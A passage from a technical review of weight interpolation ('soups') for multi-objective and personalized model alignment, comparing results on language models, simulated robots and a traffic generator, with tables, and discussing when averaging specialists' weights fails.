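Merging has a clearer advantage when users' wishes change. Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They trained two new specialists and kept the other six unchanged, but retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59.1% of the decided comparisons, a bigger lead than in the first test. However, they report no human evaluation of this second test, and crowdworkers had disagreed with GPT-4 in the first.

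The merged models' sample answers are a reason for caution. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one merged model replied that it was neither, and another used the invented word "herbstalk". Jang and colleagues report no measure of fluency and print no answers from Prompted-MORL to the same question, so the mistakes may come from the small base model or the PPO training rather than from merging. GPT-4 judged the merged models close to plain Tulu-7B on general helpfulness, and the RLHF model best.

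### Later comparisons

Newer work has been less favourable to Personalized Soups. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline with the 4-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. The tests covered general question answering, prompts for an image generator and sleep coaching, with five simulated users in each. The paper's own method combines the specialist models' scores for each possible next word and learns the coefficients from a user's feedback. It beat Personalized Soups even after the researchers had tuned the coefficients for Personalized Soups. They published the comparison only as graphs, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

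Chow and colleagues conclude that the problem is averaging in an arbitrary parameter space. But their method also allows negative coefficients, which a weighted average does not, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In the three tests, their method reached 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of models trained directly for each user. Personalized Soups fell further short of those models, which is the pattern of a dominated path.

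Their results also bear on the argument that merging requires few training runs. When they removed specialists from their own method, performance fell sharply once fewer than 7 remained for question answering, 5 for image prompts, or 13 of the original 15 for sleep coaching. The number of training runs may grow slowly with the number of dimensions, but real users may need many dimensions.

In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a personalized reward model to steer a general model's choice of each word, without using specialists or changing the general model's weights. They report better results than methods that train policies for users' preferences, including Personalized Soups. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) still merges specialists, but starts with equal coefficients and adjusts them to fit a user's choices between pairs of answers.

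Other recent papers mention P-SOUPS without testing merging. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) and *PersonaVLM* (2026) use the name for a dataset built on Jang and colleagues' three dimensions. In *PersonaVLM*, a model picks the answer that suits the user in 1,800 test cases, so a high score is not evidence for or against interpolation.

### Combining traits and grading one trait

The preferences that Jang and colleagues call "conflicting" conflict mostly between users. One user wants friendly answers and another wants unfriendly ones, so each gets a different set of specialists. A single user's preferences may be in some tension, since it is hard to be both concise and expert, but they are never direct opposites. The paper reports no merge of models trained on opposite preferences and no results for different merging coefficients.

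The difference is easy to see in the weights. Let θ₀ be the base model, and let τ be the change that training made to it for each specialist. With equal coefficients, the model for a user who wants expert, concise and friendly answers is

θ₀ + ⅓(τ_expert + τ_concise + τ_friendly).

This merge succeeds if the three changes can exist side by side, each at a third of its strength. A model for someone who wants moderately friendly answers would instead be

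θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ_friendly + λτ_unfriendly.

Here both changes act on the same trait in opposite directions, so friendliness must fall steadily as λ rises. In the simplest case, the two changes are exact opposites, and the model at λ = 0.5 is the base model. But two separate training runs don't necessarily produce opposite changes.

The judges couldn't have detected a moderate preference either. They decided which of two answers was friendlier, so they could never penalize an answer for being too friendly.

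The experiment provides some evidence about two of the four failures. There was probably no interior collapse for these combinations, because the merged models clearly beat plain Tulu-7B, which would be unlikely if averaging had destroyed all three traits. The merged models also performed about as well as a model trained on the same combinations, so there is no clear sign of a dominated path.

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on texts from each extreme of five attributes: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humor. They then interpolated between the two LoRA specialists for each attribute, had every model continue 1,000 story prompts, and scored the results with a classifier. All five scores rose smoothly with the coefficient, almost linearly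 for politeness, formality and simplicity. Sentiment and humor had flat stretches near one or both ends, where changing the coefficient had little effect. Perplexity never exceeded that of the worse specialist. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) had already found no loss in perplexity when interpolating between models tuned on positive and negative film reviews.

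This is good evidence that interpolating between opposites can produce intermediate degrees of a trait, at least for writing style. But the specialists learned by imitating texts, and reinforcement learning on opposed rewards may change the weights differently. The score is also an average of the classifier's probabilities, so 0.5 for politeness could mean that every text was moderately polite, as a user who asked for moderate politeness would want, or that half were very polite and half were rude.

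Merging can control one trait well but several traits together less accurately. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned the newer Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues showing high or low levels of five personality traits. When they multiplied a single specialist's weight change by factors from 0.1 to 2 and added it to the base model, the trait's score in a personality interview followed the factor closely, with a correlation above 0.9. They then added changes for all five traits at once, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The correlation between requested and measured levels averaged 0.575 for plain addition and 0.646 for the best variant, which randomly drops half of each change and scales up the rest to reduce interference.

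Describing the five traits in the prompt, with no training, gave 0.834. The comparison between one trait and five is not quite fair, because Sun and colleagues had to keep each factor at 0.4 or below in the combined models. Higher factors made the models worse at following instructions. Prompting still did better than merging here, whereas Jang and colleagues had found the reverse with Tulu-7B. Newer models may be better at following such prompts. The advantage did not extend to free writing, where the correlation between the requested traits and the language was only 0.289 for prompting and 0.304 for the best merge.

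Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis had better results when combining attributes. When they mixed all five, changing the coefficient for one usually had little effect on the others. The exceptions occurred when specialists unintentionally shared a trait. In mixtures of the humorous, formal and simple specialists, the scores for humor and formality were high near more than one specialist and closer to neutral in between. Moving the mixture towards the humorous specialist could therefore lower the humor score before raising it.

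## Robot control: policies that lose both objectives when interpolated

The language and image specialists described above began as copies of a pretrained network. Robot controllers are usually much smaller, and researchers often train them from random weights. In a 2026 test on a simulated running robot, the policy made by averaging two specialists' weights scored about a third as much on both objectives as policies closer to either specialist.

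### Two teachers and a simulated cheetah

*LEMUR* proposes a way to train a set of robot policies from the preferences of several people, whom it calls teachers. In an appendix, Adikari and colleagues test whether interpolating between two specialists would do instead. The robot is a simulated cheetah. Over an episode it earns a forward reward F for its speed and pays a control cost C for its effort. The two teachers are programs that value these differently:

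A = 0.6F − 0.4C and B = 0.4F − 0.6C.

Adikari and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each teacher's preferences, using comparisons between short clips of movement. They then trained one policy on each reward model with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates future reward. Both actors started from the same weights. The researchers interpolated all of the actors' weights and scored the resulting policies on the teachers' true rewards, using five random seeds and ten test episodes. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the two returns.

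| λ | Return to A | Return to B | A ÷ B | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2332 ± 549 | 1485 ± 360 | 1.57 | 4025 | 208 |
| 0.4 | 1029 ± 42 | 636 ± 28 | 1.62 | 1815 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 820 ± 65 | 498 ± 44 | 1.65 | 1463 | 146 |
| 0.6 | 896 ± 180 | 546 ± 119 | 1.64 | 1597 | 154 |
| 0.8 | 2428 ± 299 | 1548 ± 195 | 1.57 | 4189 | 213 |

Changing λ affected how well the cheetah ran but hardly changed the trade-off between speed and effort. Both returns dropped by about two thirds between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, then recovered. The drop was much larger than the variation between seeds. The policies at 0.2 and 0.8 were almost identical in speed and effort, although the first was mostly A's specialist and the second mostly B's. If λ controlled the preference, the policy at 0.8 should have been slower and used less effort. It was slightly faster and used slightly more, though differences this small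 could be chance.

The steady ratio between the returns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control cost is small compared with the forward reward and any policy with no control cost would have a ratio of exactly 1.5. F and C are more informative. The midpoint policy uses 30% less effort than the policy at λ = 0.2 but earns 64% less forward reward, so it uses nearly twice as much effort per unit of forward reward.

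Every user has a better option than the midpoint, even one who cares mostly about saving effort. The policy at λ = 0.2 beats the midpoint for anyone who puts more than about 2% of the weight on speed. A cheetah that stood still would score about zero on both F and C, which beats the midpoint for anyone who puts less than 9% of the weight on speed.

The table omits the specialists themselves, at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so we can't compare the midpoint directly with the chord. The midpoint is very unlikely to reach it, because the two specialists' returns for teacher A would then have to average 820 or less, while the policies at λ = 0.2 and 0.8 both scored over 2300. Even without the missing figures, the results contradict the concave rewards assumed in the theory of Rewarded Soups. A concave reward at λ = 0.5 can't fall below the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8, which is 2380 for teacher A.

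Adikari and colleagues' own method found a much better compromise on the same robot. They report a welfare score that gives two thirds of the weight to the less satisfied teacher and one third to the other. Their method's best policy scored 4886, while by the same formula the midpoint policy scores about 605 and the policy at λ = 0.8 about 1841. The comparison favours their method because they take the best of six policies, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference from the midpoint.

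### The teachers nearly agree

Conflict between the rewards is a poor explanation for the cheetah result. Rame and colleagues suggested that opposed rewards might push specialists apart and break linear mode connectivity, and *LEMUR* describes the teachers as conflicting, with B favoring a slow, efficient gait. But F is about 20 times C in the faster policies, so most of the reward under both teachers comes from speed. Teacher B's reward rises as long as each extra unit of forward reward adds less than 0.67 units of control cost, and these policies incur about 0.05 per unit on average. Both teachers' rewards therefore favored running fast.

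Adikari and colleagues tested teachers who disagree more, with preference weights as far apart as [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9], but only with their own method. A more useful test of interpolation would be to train two policies for the *same* teacher, from the same starting weights but with different random seeds, and average their weights. If the averaged policy still collapsed, conflict between teachers could not be the cause.

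Their explanation is that averaging relies on the models staying in a shared, linearly connected region of the weights. This fits the result, since losing connectivity means that performance falls along the line between the models, but it is a conjecture about the cause. They don't report how far apart the policies' weights were or try a different starting point, and they tested only one robot and one pair of teachers. They say the two policies shared "the same initialization", but not whether those weights were random or already trained.

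### How two good policies can average to a useless one

Because of permutation symmetry, averaging the weights of two policies can produce one that fails even when the originals behave identically. The hidden units in a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Suppose a balancing robot measures its tilt x, which is positive when it leans forward, and should push back with a force equal to x. A network with two hidden units can compute the force as

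f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x).

In policy P, unit 1 responds to forward tilt (w₁ = 1, v₁ = 1) and unit 2 to backward tilt (w₂ = −1, v₂ = −1). Policy Q has the same two units in the opposite order. Both policies give f(x) = x. But the average of their weights is zero in all four positions, so the halfway policy never pushes at all. For other coefficients, the force is

f(x) = (1 − 2λ)²x,

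which is 36% of the correct force at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, and only 4% at 0.4 and 0.6. The robot gets worse at balancing and then better again, with no conflict between objectives anywhere. This resembles the cheetah's results, though other causes could produce a similar dip.

Swapping the two units in Q before averaging solves the problem here. A real layer is harder to match because n units have n! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits for 512 units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives methods for finding a good match between independently trained networks.

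Two policies that start from the same random weights have their units in the same order, so the example doesn't apply to them directly. But the units don't have settled functions yet. Early training determines which unit responds to forward tilt, and a small difference in early experience can give the same unit a different function in each copy. Reinforcement learning probably makes this worse. Unlike image classifiers trained on the same photographs, robot policies learn from their own movements, so two policies that take slightly different first steps soon have different training data. Pretraining settles many of the units' functions before the copies separate, so fewer can diverge during fine-tuning.

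Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers fit this account, since starting from the same random weights was not enough for them and they also had to share the first part of training. But a shared random start is sometimes enough. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024) interpolates between classifiers that began with the same random weights. Accuracy held up along the line on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) but not on CIFAR-10 (10 categories). When the learning rate was lowered to 0.0003, accuracy held up on CIFAR-10 too. Even if the cheetah policies began from random weights, the training settings may have mattered as much as the starting point.

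The dip could also occur because the two cheetahs learned different gaits, and no reordering of units would turn one gait into the other. When Adikari and colleagues gave the feedback themselves instead of using the programmed teachers, the policy trained for speed took long, bounding strides and the one trained for low effort moved in a crouch. Matching up the two actors' units before averaging their weights would help separate this explanation from mismatched units. If the dip disappeared, mismatched units were probably the cause.

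### A humanoid that could already walk

Rame and colleagues had much better results with a simulated humanoid. Its reward was

velocity − α × (sum of squared actions),

where α sets the penalty for effort. The "risky" specialist trained with α = 0 and the "cautious" one with α = 1. The interpolated policies scored above the chord, so there was no interior collapse. A policy trained directly at α = 0.5 did slightly better than the soups, which makes this a mildly dominated path.

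Rame and colleagues first trained one policy for 500 million steps of simulation, then fine-tuned each of these specialists from it for 100 million more. The specialists therefore shared five sixths of their training, whereas the image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues needed to share only 3% to 20%. The shared policy was trained with α = 0.1, which is the reward of a user with μ = 0.1 and already a compromise between the two rewards. Both specialists therefore started from a policy that could walk and already took some account of effort.

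Keeping the input normalization fixed may also have helped. The humanoid's network receives sensor readings rescaled by their average and spread, which Rame and colleagues computed during pretraining and then froze. If each specialist had kept updating its own statistics, corresponding weights in the two networks would have multiplied differently scaled readings, and averaging the weights would have made less sense.

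The success also doesn't seem to depend on a particular pair of runs. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned specialists with several learning rates and other settings, interpolated between specialists from different runs, and got similar results each time.

Pretraining is a plausible explanation for why interpolation worked for the humanoid and failed for the cheetah, but the experiments also differ in several other ways. The humanoid experiment used PPO and exact rewards, while the cheetah experiment used soft actor-critic and learned rewards. Rame and colleagues included pretraining because they expected interpolation to fail without it, but they report no comparison with humanoid specialists trained from scratch. Repeating the cheetah experiment from a policy that can already run would directly test whether pretraining matters.

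Earlier studies tried to combine control policies by their weights. Lawson and Qureshi (2023) averaged the weights of decision transformers, which treat control as predicting the next action in a sequence. Gaya and colleagues (2022) trained policies from scratch with a method that enforced connectivity between them. Their result suggests that policies can be connected without pretraining, but they used a single reward, so they could not test compromises between objectives.

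### A pretrained traffic generator

SAGE, a traffic generator built by Nie and colleagues, also used pretraining. It plans a path for a car meant to endanger a self-driving car under test. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned both specialists from DenseTNT, a network already trained to predict how real drivers move, using 370 recorded traffic scenes and a method related to DPO. One specialist was trained with a weight of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on realism, and the other with the reverse, so each had some training on the other's main objective.

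Their theorem, described in the section on Rewarded Soups, limits how far the best soup can fall short of the best possible model. It assumes that the rewards are smooth and strongly concave, and that each specialist has reached the exact optimum for its own mix of rewards. It also treats training on pairs of better and worse paths as if that training maximized a reward directly. In a simpler version, each reward is shaped like an upside-down bowl that curves equally in every direction. The best models for all preferences then lie on one straight line that passes through both specialists, so for any preference between their training mixes (here 0.1 to 0.9), some soup is exactly optimal. The theorem does not apply to the cheetah, because its rewards were not concave along the line between the specialists.

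Nie and colleagues tested the generator against four kinds of car. The table covers two of them, one that replayed a recorded drive and could not react, and one driven by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The setting runs from 0 (realistic) to 1 (dangerous). An attack succeeds if it causes a collision.

| Car under test | Setting | Successful attacks | Danger reward | Penalty for unnatural driving |
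|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | 0 | 16.3% | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| Recorded drive | 0.5 | 50.4% | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| Recorded drive | 1 | 76.2% | 4.12 | 1.43 |
| Trained driver | 0 | 11.2% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Trained driver | 0.5 | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Trained driver | 1 | 28.4% | 1.40 | 1.47 |

Every score moves in the expected direction. Against the recorded drive, the middle setting gives 48% of the full increase in danger for only 14% of the increase in the penalty. Against the trained driver, it gives only 14% of the increase in danger for the same 14% of the increase in the penalty. Its scores in that test lie almost exactly on the straight line between the two ends' scores, but close to the realistic end. The coefficient is miscalibrated, since someone who asks for moderately dangerous traffic gets mild traffic. A likely reason is that a driver who can react avoids the milder threats.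 The same generator can therefore need a different mapping from preference to λ for each car it is used to test.

The interpolated weights only partly determine these results, because the model proposes several paths and SAGE picks the one that scores best on the user's own mix of danger and realism. The paper also describes the table's settings inconsistently, as points on the interpolation curve in the text but as weights used in training in the caption.

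Nie and colleagues measured some of the geometry that *LEMUR* leaves to conjecture. Fine-tuning moved the two specialists' weights in directions less than 90 degrees apart, so partly in the same direction. Interpolating the weights also gave more realistic traffic, at any given level of danger, than averaging the specialists' planned paths. But the best trade-offs weren't on the line between the specialists. Nie and colleagues found models with higher rewards and lower penalties than those on the interpolated front by moving the weights beyond that line, further along the directions of fine-tuning.

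## Language models: how distance and pretraining affect interpolation

Specialist language models nearly always start from a shared pretrained network, as the humanoid and the traffic generator did. But separate fine-tuning can still move two copies so far apart that averaging their weights gives a useless model. Whether this happens seems to depend on how long the copies train separately and how much pretraining they shared.

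Most of the evidence is about capability, such as the share of maths problems a model solves, rather than preference. This kind of evidence can show that interpolation fails more easily than it can show that it works. An interpolated model that can no longer write a working program can't serve any user's preference well, but one that keeps its abilities may still lack the intended preference.

### Qwen2.5 and its coding descendant

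Qwen2.5 is a family of open language models that Alibaba released in 2024. To make Qwen2.5-Coder, its developers trained the base models on about 5.5 trillion more tokens (words or parts of words) to specialize them in programming. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) interpolated between the base and Coder models at three sizes. They tested the interpolated models on MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems, and on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter models, with the chord calculated from the scores of the base and Coder models.

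| Model | MBPP | Mean of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base (λ = 0) | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Interpolated (λ = 0.4) | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Chord at λ = 0.4 | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| Coder (λ = 1) | 68.8% | 65.1% |

This is an interior collapse. Random guessing would score about 31% on the general tests, so the interpolated model kept only about a third of the base model's advantage over guessing. Interpolated models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters also did worse than both endpoint models on both scores.

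The collapse contradicts the claim in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint always satisfy linear mode connectivity. The paper builds on the finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that fine-tuned copies stay in one basin, a connected region of low loss. It assumes that this basin is roughly convex, so that a straight line between two points in it stays inside. The claim covers only fine-tuning, and training on 5.5 trillion tokens arguably counts as further pretraining. But the claim sets no limit on how long fine-tuning can last, so a developer can't use it to determine when the guarantee stops applying.

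Yang and colleagues also point out that the weights of the two models they interpolate have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length. Whether a difference of that size harms the interpolated model depends on how sharply the loss curves between the two.

### Training length and distance

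Baumann and colleagues found no such collapse in an ordinary fine-tuning run. They trained all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 99,000 worked solutions to maths problems. They saved 15 checkpoints between step 50 and step 20,000 and interpolated between the starting model and each one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed smoothly with λ for every checkpoint.

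The most obvious difference between the two tests is the amount of training. At 16 examples per step, the small model had processed 320,000 examples by step 20,000. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per example, that is at most about 0.66 billion tokens, less than 1/8,000 of the extra training behind Qwen2.5-Coder. Longer training usually moves the weights further, and under Song and Zheng's bound, the damage from averaging can grow with the square of the distance.

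Distance is therefore a plausible cause, but the tests also differ in model family and training data. The smooth curves come only from maths problems, which the fine-tuning was meant to improve, so they would not show a dip in other abilities. One test used under a billion tokens and the other 5.5 trillion, and connectivity could break anywhere in between. Rame and colleagues found that doubling the training did no harm, but their result applies to the short end of this range.

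Both tests interpolate between a model and another trained from it, whereas a rewarded soup interpolates between two specialists trained from the same starting model. Suppose each specialist has moved a distance d from the start. The squared distance between them is 2d² if they moved at right angles and 4d² if they moved in opposite directions. The bound on the damage at the midpoint is then two or four times as large as the bound between the starting model and either specialist. Smooth curves from the starting model to each specialist therefore don't guarantee a smooth curve between the specialists.

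An older result suggests that distance may not be the only cause. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2023) compared text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same task. The classifiers fell into groups that were well connected internally but separated from each other by large barriers. On test sentences designed to reveal their strategies, one group relied mainly on which words were present, while another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. These were small classifiers from an earlier generation of language models, but if the same happens in chat models, two specialists that earn their rewards by different strategies could be disconnected even after short training.

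### More pretraining before the split

The experiments above varied the later training but kept the pretraining fixed. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, varied the pretraining instead. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 to 400 billion tokens of web text, and added larger or longer-trained models from the open OLMo 2 family. They then trained specialists from each starting model for 20 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest model, and interpolated between the specialists in steps of 0.1.

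The main pairs matched a model trained on maths with one trained on either instruction data or ordinary web text. GSM8K measured maths, the reading-comprehension test DROP measured the effect of the instruction data, and three multiple-choice tests measured general language ability. At 13 billion parameters, only the maths and instruction pair was available. The third column of the table is calculated from the token counts.

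| Parameters | Shared pretraining (tokens) | Share of each specialist's training in common | Interpolated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 50% | Below the chord |
| 1 billion | 400 billion | 95% | Close to the chord |
| 1 billion | 4 trillion | 99.5% | Slightly above the chord |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 99.5% | Clearly above the chord |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 99.8% | Clearly above the chord |

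(*Diffract* uses "concave" for results below the chord, the opposite of its meaning in the theory of Rewarded Soups.)

The first two rows are the cleanest evidence that pretraining matters, because Borodin and colleagues trained both models themselves on the same kind of text. Comparing the two models pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, both from the OLMo developers, suggests that size helps too. The largest model differs from the others in size, pretraining and length of specialization, so we can't tell which of these differences explains its result.

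The chord in these results is a line on a plot of one score against the other, so the plot can't show whether the coefficient is miscalibrated.

Borodin and colleagues suspect that the improvement is related to how specialization changes attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words affect the current one. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, specialization changed the heads fairly evenly. After 4 trillion, it changed some heads much more than others, and some of those changed mainly in specialists for one domain. Two specialists with changes in different heads might interfere less when averaged. However, the experiments show only that uneven changes and better interpolation appear together.

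At every pretraining budget and model size, a model trained on a mixture of both domains, the equivalent here of scalarized training, did better than the interpolated models. For maths and instruction data, the mixture contained 10 billion tokens of each, half as many in total as the two specialists used between them. The comparison isn't exact, because the instruction specialist also trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, which the mixture left out. Longer pretraining lifted the interpolated models above the chord, but their path was still dominated.

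Pairs that include a code specialist are less informative. Training on code raised the 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on a set of programming problems only from 4% to 9%, so there was little skill to interpolate.

Interpolation can also fail when training starts from a well-pretrained model, if the later training is long enough. Qwen2.5-Coder's later training used 275 times as many tokens as a 20-billion-token specialization run, and its interpolated models collapsed at all three sizes.

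### When a score rises steadily with λ

Even without a collapse, a score can move the wrong way over part of the range. Yang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. They interpolate between an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Thinking model, which reasons at length first, with λ as the share of the Thinking model. Let a₀ and a₁ be the two models' accuracies. The accuracy of an interpolated model is then

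a(λ) = (1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁ + δ(λ),

where δ is the deviation from the chord. The slope of this curve is the gap a₁ − a₀ plus the slope of δ. If δ always changes more slowly than the gap, the total slope stays positive and accuracy rises steadily. Their theorem also assumes that the Thinking model is at least as likely as the Instruct model to answer each question correctly, but the proof uses only the average gap.

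The table shows why the gap matters by applying the same hypothetical deviation to a pair of models 20 points apart and a pair 4 points apart. The deviation, δ = −16λ(1 − λ), lowers the score by 4 points at the midpoint and by less towards the ends.

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Score with a 20-point gap | 60 | 62 | 66 | 72 | 80 |
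| Score with a 4-point gap | 76 | 74 | 74 | 76 | 80 |

At its steepest, the deviation changes by 16 points per unit of λ. If the endpoints' scores differ by 20 points, the score rises throughout, although it stays below the straight line between the endpoints. If they differ by only 4 points, the score falls at first and returns to its starting level only at λ = 0.75. For a sag of this shape, the gap between the endpoints must be at least four times the sag's depth to prevent a reversal, so even a shallow sag can cause one when the endpoints' scores are close.

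In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) interpolated between two models with 14 billion parameters, a reasoning model at λ = 0 and an instruction-tuned model at λ = 1. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, level 2 | 94.4% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
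| Accuracy, level 5 | 81.3% | 77.6% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| Tokens per answer, level 5 | 4,731 | 3,664 | 2,609 | 1,444 | 851 | 759 |

On level 2, the two original models are about 1 point apart, and accuracy falls and recovers twice. On level 5, they are 27 points apart, and accuracy falls at every step. The level 2 dip at λ = 0.4 is 7 fewer correct answers out of 90, so chance may explain part of it. Lan and colleagues suggest that the irregularities come from small mismatches between the two models, such as different prompt formats and settings for encoding word positions.

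The level 5 results also show that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Between λ = 0.6 and 0.8, the deviation from the chord changes at 44 points per unit of λ, well above the 27-point gap. Accuracy still falls steadily because that change is in the same direction as the overall fall.

The gap between the specialists on each reward matters in the same way for preferences. A helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist should score far apart on both rewards, so a moderate sag need not cause a reversal. Reversals are more likely on a quality that both specialists have to a similar degree, such as factual accuracy, or when the rewards nearly agree, as they did for the cheetah.

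Length of answer is closer to something a user might have a preference about, and the last row of the table shows it falling steadily. But a steady response can still be badly calibrated. For the version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues report these averages on MATH-500:

| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 1,741 | 1,933 | 3,213 | 4,617 | 6,668 |
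| Answers with explicit reasoning | 0% | 0% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Moving the weights 30% of the way from one model to the other produces only 4% of the full increase in answer length. Most of the change in how often the model reasons explicitly occurs between λ = 0.3 and 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the average length is intermediate partly because some answers contain explicit reasoning and others contain none, so a user who wanted a moderate amount of reasoning on every question might not get it.

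### Reversals that improve the score

A reversal can also occur when interpolation improves the score. If the deviation in the example above were positive, the scores for the pair 4 points apart would be 76, 80, 82, 82 and 80. The score would fall at the end but stay above the chord at every intermediate point. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found small gains of this kind near the ends of the line between image classifiers.

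Researchers trained 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, starting each from different random weights. They then paired the networks and used a method from *Git Re-Basin* to reorder the hidden units in one of each pair to match the other. In the widest networks for which they report averages, mixing in 10% of the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, or 18 more correct images out of 10,000. Accuracy then dropped as the mixture approached equal parts. Without reordering, the 10% mixture lowered accuracy by 0.07 points.

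The gain seems to depend on moving towards another trained network. When Kiss and colleagues moved the same distance in a random direction, average accuracy hardly changed. The gain also disappeared when they took a random half of the other network's weights and reversed their differences from the first network's weights, keeping the size of each difference the same. Gains were often larger for less accurate networks. After they set 95% of the weights to zero, accuracy was only about 75%, and mixing raised it by about 1.5 points.

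These classifiers did not start from the same weights, unlike language-model specialists. But Rame and colleagues saw a similar bend with their image generator, as did Lan and colleagues with two 32-billion-parameter language models. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the reasoning model scored 75.4%, the mixture with 20% of the instruction-tuned model scored 83.6%, and the instruction-tuned model scored 64.9%. The mixture's answers were also 28% shorter on average. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may come from finishing more solutions within the limit.

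Even a gain complicates control, because a user who asks for slightly less of a quality may get slightly more.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Rewarded soups are trained with reinforcement learning, whereas most of the models above were trained to predict text. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* found a barrier between RIFT and DPO models, so some preference methods can break connectivity even when both models start from the same weights. Like the earlier studies, though, it tested capability rather than preferences.

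Baumann and colleagues come closer to preferences in their main experiments, although they don't interpolate between two specialists. They train one model on a series of tasks, and after each stretch of training on a single task, they keep only a fraction λ of the change in the weights. If the weights partway along these changes gave broken models, keeping a fraction of the change should do much worse than keeping all of it.

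Keeping only a fraction of the change from fine-tuning improved the average score across tasks in every setting, for at least some fractions. One setting used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on four kinds of puzzle. Keeping 60% of each change gave the best average. Undoing part of a change restored much of the performance on other puzzles after supervised fine-tuning, but little after GRPO. Baumann and colleagues suggest that GRPO had disturbed the other skills less to begin with, because the model learned from its own answers. If GRPO also moves the weights less, specialists trained with it should be easier to average, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

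Another setting used six simulated users with preferences about style. Two disagreed about whether answers should open with remarks such as "Certainly", and two about whether they should open with praise. The remaining two wanted no emojis and short, precise sentences. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned from each user's complaints, in stretches of 4, 8 or 16 conversations with one user at a time. A larger model then judged whether the trained model's answers suited each user better than the original model's answers.

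Keeping 40% of each change worked best for stretches of 4 conversations, and 20% worked best for longer stretches. Some fractions improved the results both for the user whose feedback the model had just received and for the other users. This is encouraging, but the stretches were very short, at most 48 weight updates each, so the model had little chance to move far. The score also averages over users who want opposite things, so a model could score well by pleasing some users and disappointing others, without giving anyone a moderate amount of praise.

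## Multi-objective decoding: why the best compromise may not lie between the weights

Interpolated models can keep all their abilities and still miss the best compromise, because that compromise may not lie on the line between the specialists' weights. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out the best compromise when training penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point. They proved that averaging weights can't always reach it, and proposed combining the specialists' predictions instead, a method they call multi-objective decoding (MOD).

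### The best compromise is a product of probabilities

A model trained only to raise a reward tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Specialist i maximizes

(average of Rᵢ(y)) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a whole answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are the same. The policy with the highest penalized reward is

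πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Rᵢ(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

A user's weighted reward has the same kind of solution. Since the preference weights add up to 1, the solution splits into one factor per specialist:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Σ μᵢRᵢ(y)/β) = Π [π_ref(y) · exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)]^μᵢ ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^μᵢ.

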